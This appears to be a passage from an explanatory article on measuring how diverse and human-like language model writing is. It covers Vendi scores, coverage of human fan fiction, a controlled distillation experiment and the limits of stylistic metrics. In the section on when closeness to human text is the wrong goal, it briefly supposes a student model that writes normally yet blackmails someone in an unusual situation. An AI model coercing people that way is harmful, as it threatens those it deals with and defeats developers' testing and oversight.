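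The Vendi score estimates how many completely different texts would be as diverse as the collection. To calculate it, put the similarity of every pair of n texts in an n × n table, divide every entry by n, and find the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

If all the texts are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If n texts have nothing in common with each other, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Two texts with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. By this measure, the 826 model essays were about as diverse in style as one and a half completely different styles.

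The result for meaning may reflect the essay topics more than the writers, because essays on many topics will differ in content whoever writes them. Comparing several essays on the same topic would be a better test. The result for style partly reflects the number of writers, because many people wrote the human essays, and one person's essays would probably also be fairly uniform in style. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing several continuations of the same story by one version of OLMo. The variation in style fell by more than half between the base model and the final one.

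Diversity scores also do not measure how close a collection of texts is to human writing. A model could score well by writing in hundreds of styles that no person uses. The OLMo base model, for example, scored well with about six times the variation of human writing.

### Coverage of the human range

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the human range a model reaches. They collected 4,000 short pieces of Harry Potter fan fiction and split them at random into two equal groups, a reference group and a comparison group. Five open models wrote stories of the same length, 200 to 250 words, at a low and a high sampling temperature. The researchers turned every text into an embedding and calculated two figures:

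- Coverage is the share of reference texts that have at least one model text within a distance ε.
- The in-boundary rate is the share of model texts that lie within ε of at least one reference text.

The threshold ε is the median distance from a reference text to its 15th nearest neighbour in the reference group. Suppose four people suggest using a rope to tie up a boat, moor a ship, make a swing and hold up trousers, and a model suggests tying up a boat, making a swing and whipping a horse. If tying up a boat is close enough to mooring a ship to count as a match, three of the four human answers have a match, so coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers match a human answer, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

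For each combination of model and temperature, Yang and colleagues compared 2,000 stories with the 2,000 reference texts. On average, the models covered 46.7% of the reference texts, while the comparison group of human texts covered 88.5%. However, 96.6% of the models' stories fell inside the human boundary, compared with 89.9% of the human texts. The models' stories were therefore more likely than other people's to resemble some human story, but they were concentrated in a smaller part of the human range. Coverage was lowest for the most unusual human texts.

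A higher temperature raised average coverage from 39.9% to 53.4%. Pooling the stories from all ten combinations gave ten times as many stories as in the human comparison group, but coverage was still about a fifth below the human figure. Coverage rises with the number of texts, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

This measure lets researchers read the texts the model missed. For the combination with the highest coverage, 89% of the covered texts named a character from the books, compared with 60% of the missed texts. The missed texts were more likely to include sentence fragments and characters from outside the series.

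The figures depend heavily on ε. The models reached 36% of the human group's coverage with a stricter ε, based on the 25th percentile instead of the median, and 82% with one based on the 90th percentile. They covered less than the human group at every setting, and also with two other types of embedding.

Two texts can also have close embeddings without being much alike. Two people and two language models compared human texts with their nearest model stories. Even among covered texts, they rated the style clearly similar in only 43% of pairs and the events in 32%, compared with 24% and 11% among uncovered texts. The embeddings mainly capture general meaning, so this study is better evidence about subject matter than about style.

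The comparison was also not quite fair to the models, which received the same one-line request thousands of times, while people chose their own ideas and wrote for a community of fans. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the request. A better test would give the model a different premise each time, taken from a human story.

### A matched pair of students

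Comparing released models shows little about the effect of distillation, because the models also differ in many other ways. In the study by Nieth and colleagues, the Qwen models had learned partly from teacher models and were among the closest to human writing, but so was Apertus, which had no teacher. The Gemma models also had a teacher, and their style was unlike that of any other family.

A developer who wants to know what a teacher's text does to a student needs a controlled experiment:

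1. Collect human answers to a set of prompts, preferably two per prompt from different people. Set aside some prompts for testing.
2. Have the teacher answer the training prompts.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the untrained model on the teacher's answers and another on the human answers, with the same settings. Repeat both with several random seeds.
4. Have the untrained model, the teacher and all the students answer the test prompts, with the same instructions and sampling settings.
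5. Measure the distance between two samples of human test answers, over many random splits, to get the noise floor.
6. Compare each model's answers with the human ones, using samples of the same size and treating each genre separately.

The human answers used for comparison must have been written by people. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, cite an analysis which found that language models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026. A recent collection of "human" reviews would therefore contain much model writing, which could make a student model's writing seem closer to human writing than it is. Text from before ChatGPT's release avoids this problem, but its subjects may be dated.

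Topics can distort the noise floor. If each prompt has only one human answer, the two human samples must come from different prompts, so the distance between them includes a difference in topic. To make the comparison fair, the developer can compare the model's answers to one group of prompts with the human answers to the other group, so that both distances include the difference in topic.

Genres need to be analyzed separately because combining them hides differences. Nieth and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the 67 features to tell model text from human text. The classifiers were 92% to 99% accurate within a single genre, but only 88% when one classifier covered all five.

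Differences in length can even reverse a result. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) studied how often a model's reply reuses grammatical patterns from the previous speaker's turn. Models trained as assistants had 56% higher odds of reusing a given pattern than their base versions, but their replies also contained more patterns and so had more chances to match. Among replies with the same number of patterns, the assistants' odds were about 40% lower. Eberstadt also compared each reply with an unrelated turn from another conversation, which the model could not have been imitating, and the assistants' replies still overlapped more than the base models' did.

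A developer can compare answers in full, as users will see them, and also cut to the same length, to check whether the style differs apart from length. Length also matters in training, because a teacher that writes longer answers than people do gives its student more text to learn from in the same number of examples. Asking the teacher for shorter answers would fix this but could also change its style, so it is safer to run the experiment both with and without that request.

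Several seeds are necessary because students trained on the same kind of data can turn out very differently, as the deleting teacher's three students did. A difference between the two kinds of student means little if students of the same kind differ as much.

### Separating inherited habits from the student's own

Suppose human answers average two participle clauses per 1,000 words. These invented results show how the comparison can separate different causes:

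| Untrained model | Teacher | Student taught by people | Student taught by the teacher | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | The student inherited the habit from the teacher |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 6 | The student already had the habit and training barely changed it |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Fine-tuning caused the habit, whoever wrote the answers |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | The teacher's text caused a habit that the teacher does not have |

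In the first row, training on the teacher's answers instead of human ones raised the student's rate from 2 to 7. The teacher's rate is 8, so the student closed 5/6 (83%) of the gap between the human-trained rate and the teacher's. A developer who compared the student only with the untrained model would see a rise from 3 to 7 and underestimate the teacher's effect, because human answers would have lowered the rate to 2. The experiments on identity claims used a control for the same reason. Shimabucoro and colleagues found changes like the one in the last row in bias and answer length.

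This arithmetic works for rates but not for distances, which have no direction. If student and teacher are both at an MMD of 0.3 from human text, the student may write exactly like the teacher or may differ from human text in other ways, and the MMD between them could be anything from 0 to 0.6. The developer therefore also has to measure the distance from student to teacher, then use feature rates to find out what changed.

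As with the classifier test, finding no difference does not prove that there is none. A student whose distance falls below the noise floor might exceed it if measured with a larger sample or different features.

### When closeness to human text is the wrong goal

Stylistic measures reveal almost nothing about whether an answer is correct. Changing a dose from 50 to 500 milligrams in a medical answer doesn't change any of the 67 grammatical rates, but it could kill the patient. Nieth and colleagues warn that the most human-like texts are not necessarily correct, fluent or convincing. A student model could also match human style on ordinary prompts and still blackmail someone in an unusual situation. Developers have to test the intended behaviour separately, using checkable answers and prompts unlike the training data.

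Nieth and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to reduce MMD. That might make the writing more natural, but MMD would no longer be an independent check, because a student could learn to match the 67 features and remain unusual in other ways. Developers would need to test with a different measure.

The measured distance also depends on which human writing the model is compared with. In the fiction study, the greatest distance between two groups of human stories was an MMD² of 0.61, more than the 0.52 between the final OLMo model and the *New Yorker* endings. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity was about 20 percentage points lower in the model's stories than in the *New Yorker* stories, but only about 6 points lower than in stories from a public website. The model wrote in much the same way in both cases, so the change in the gap came mostly from differences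 between the human stories.

For many tasks, developers do not want a model to reproduce the full range of human writing. People make spelling mistakes, leave questions half answered and insult one another, and a student model that did all of this would be a poor assistant. Li and colleagues point out that users want consistency in summaries but variety in fiction. Some assistant writing also has no obvious human equivalent, since few people write careful 400-word replies to strangers on any subject.

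In editing, human practice is a better target. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written and revised in 2021, and had three language models revise the first drafts using the same expert feedback. The students made small changes that moved their essays' meaning in various directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and their versions fell in a part of a two-dimensional map of meaning that contained no human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct only the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.
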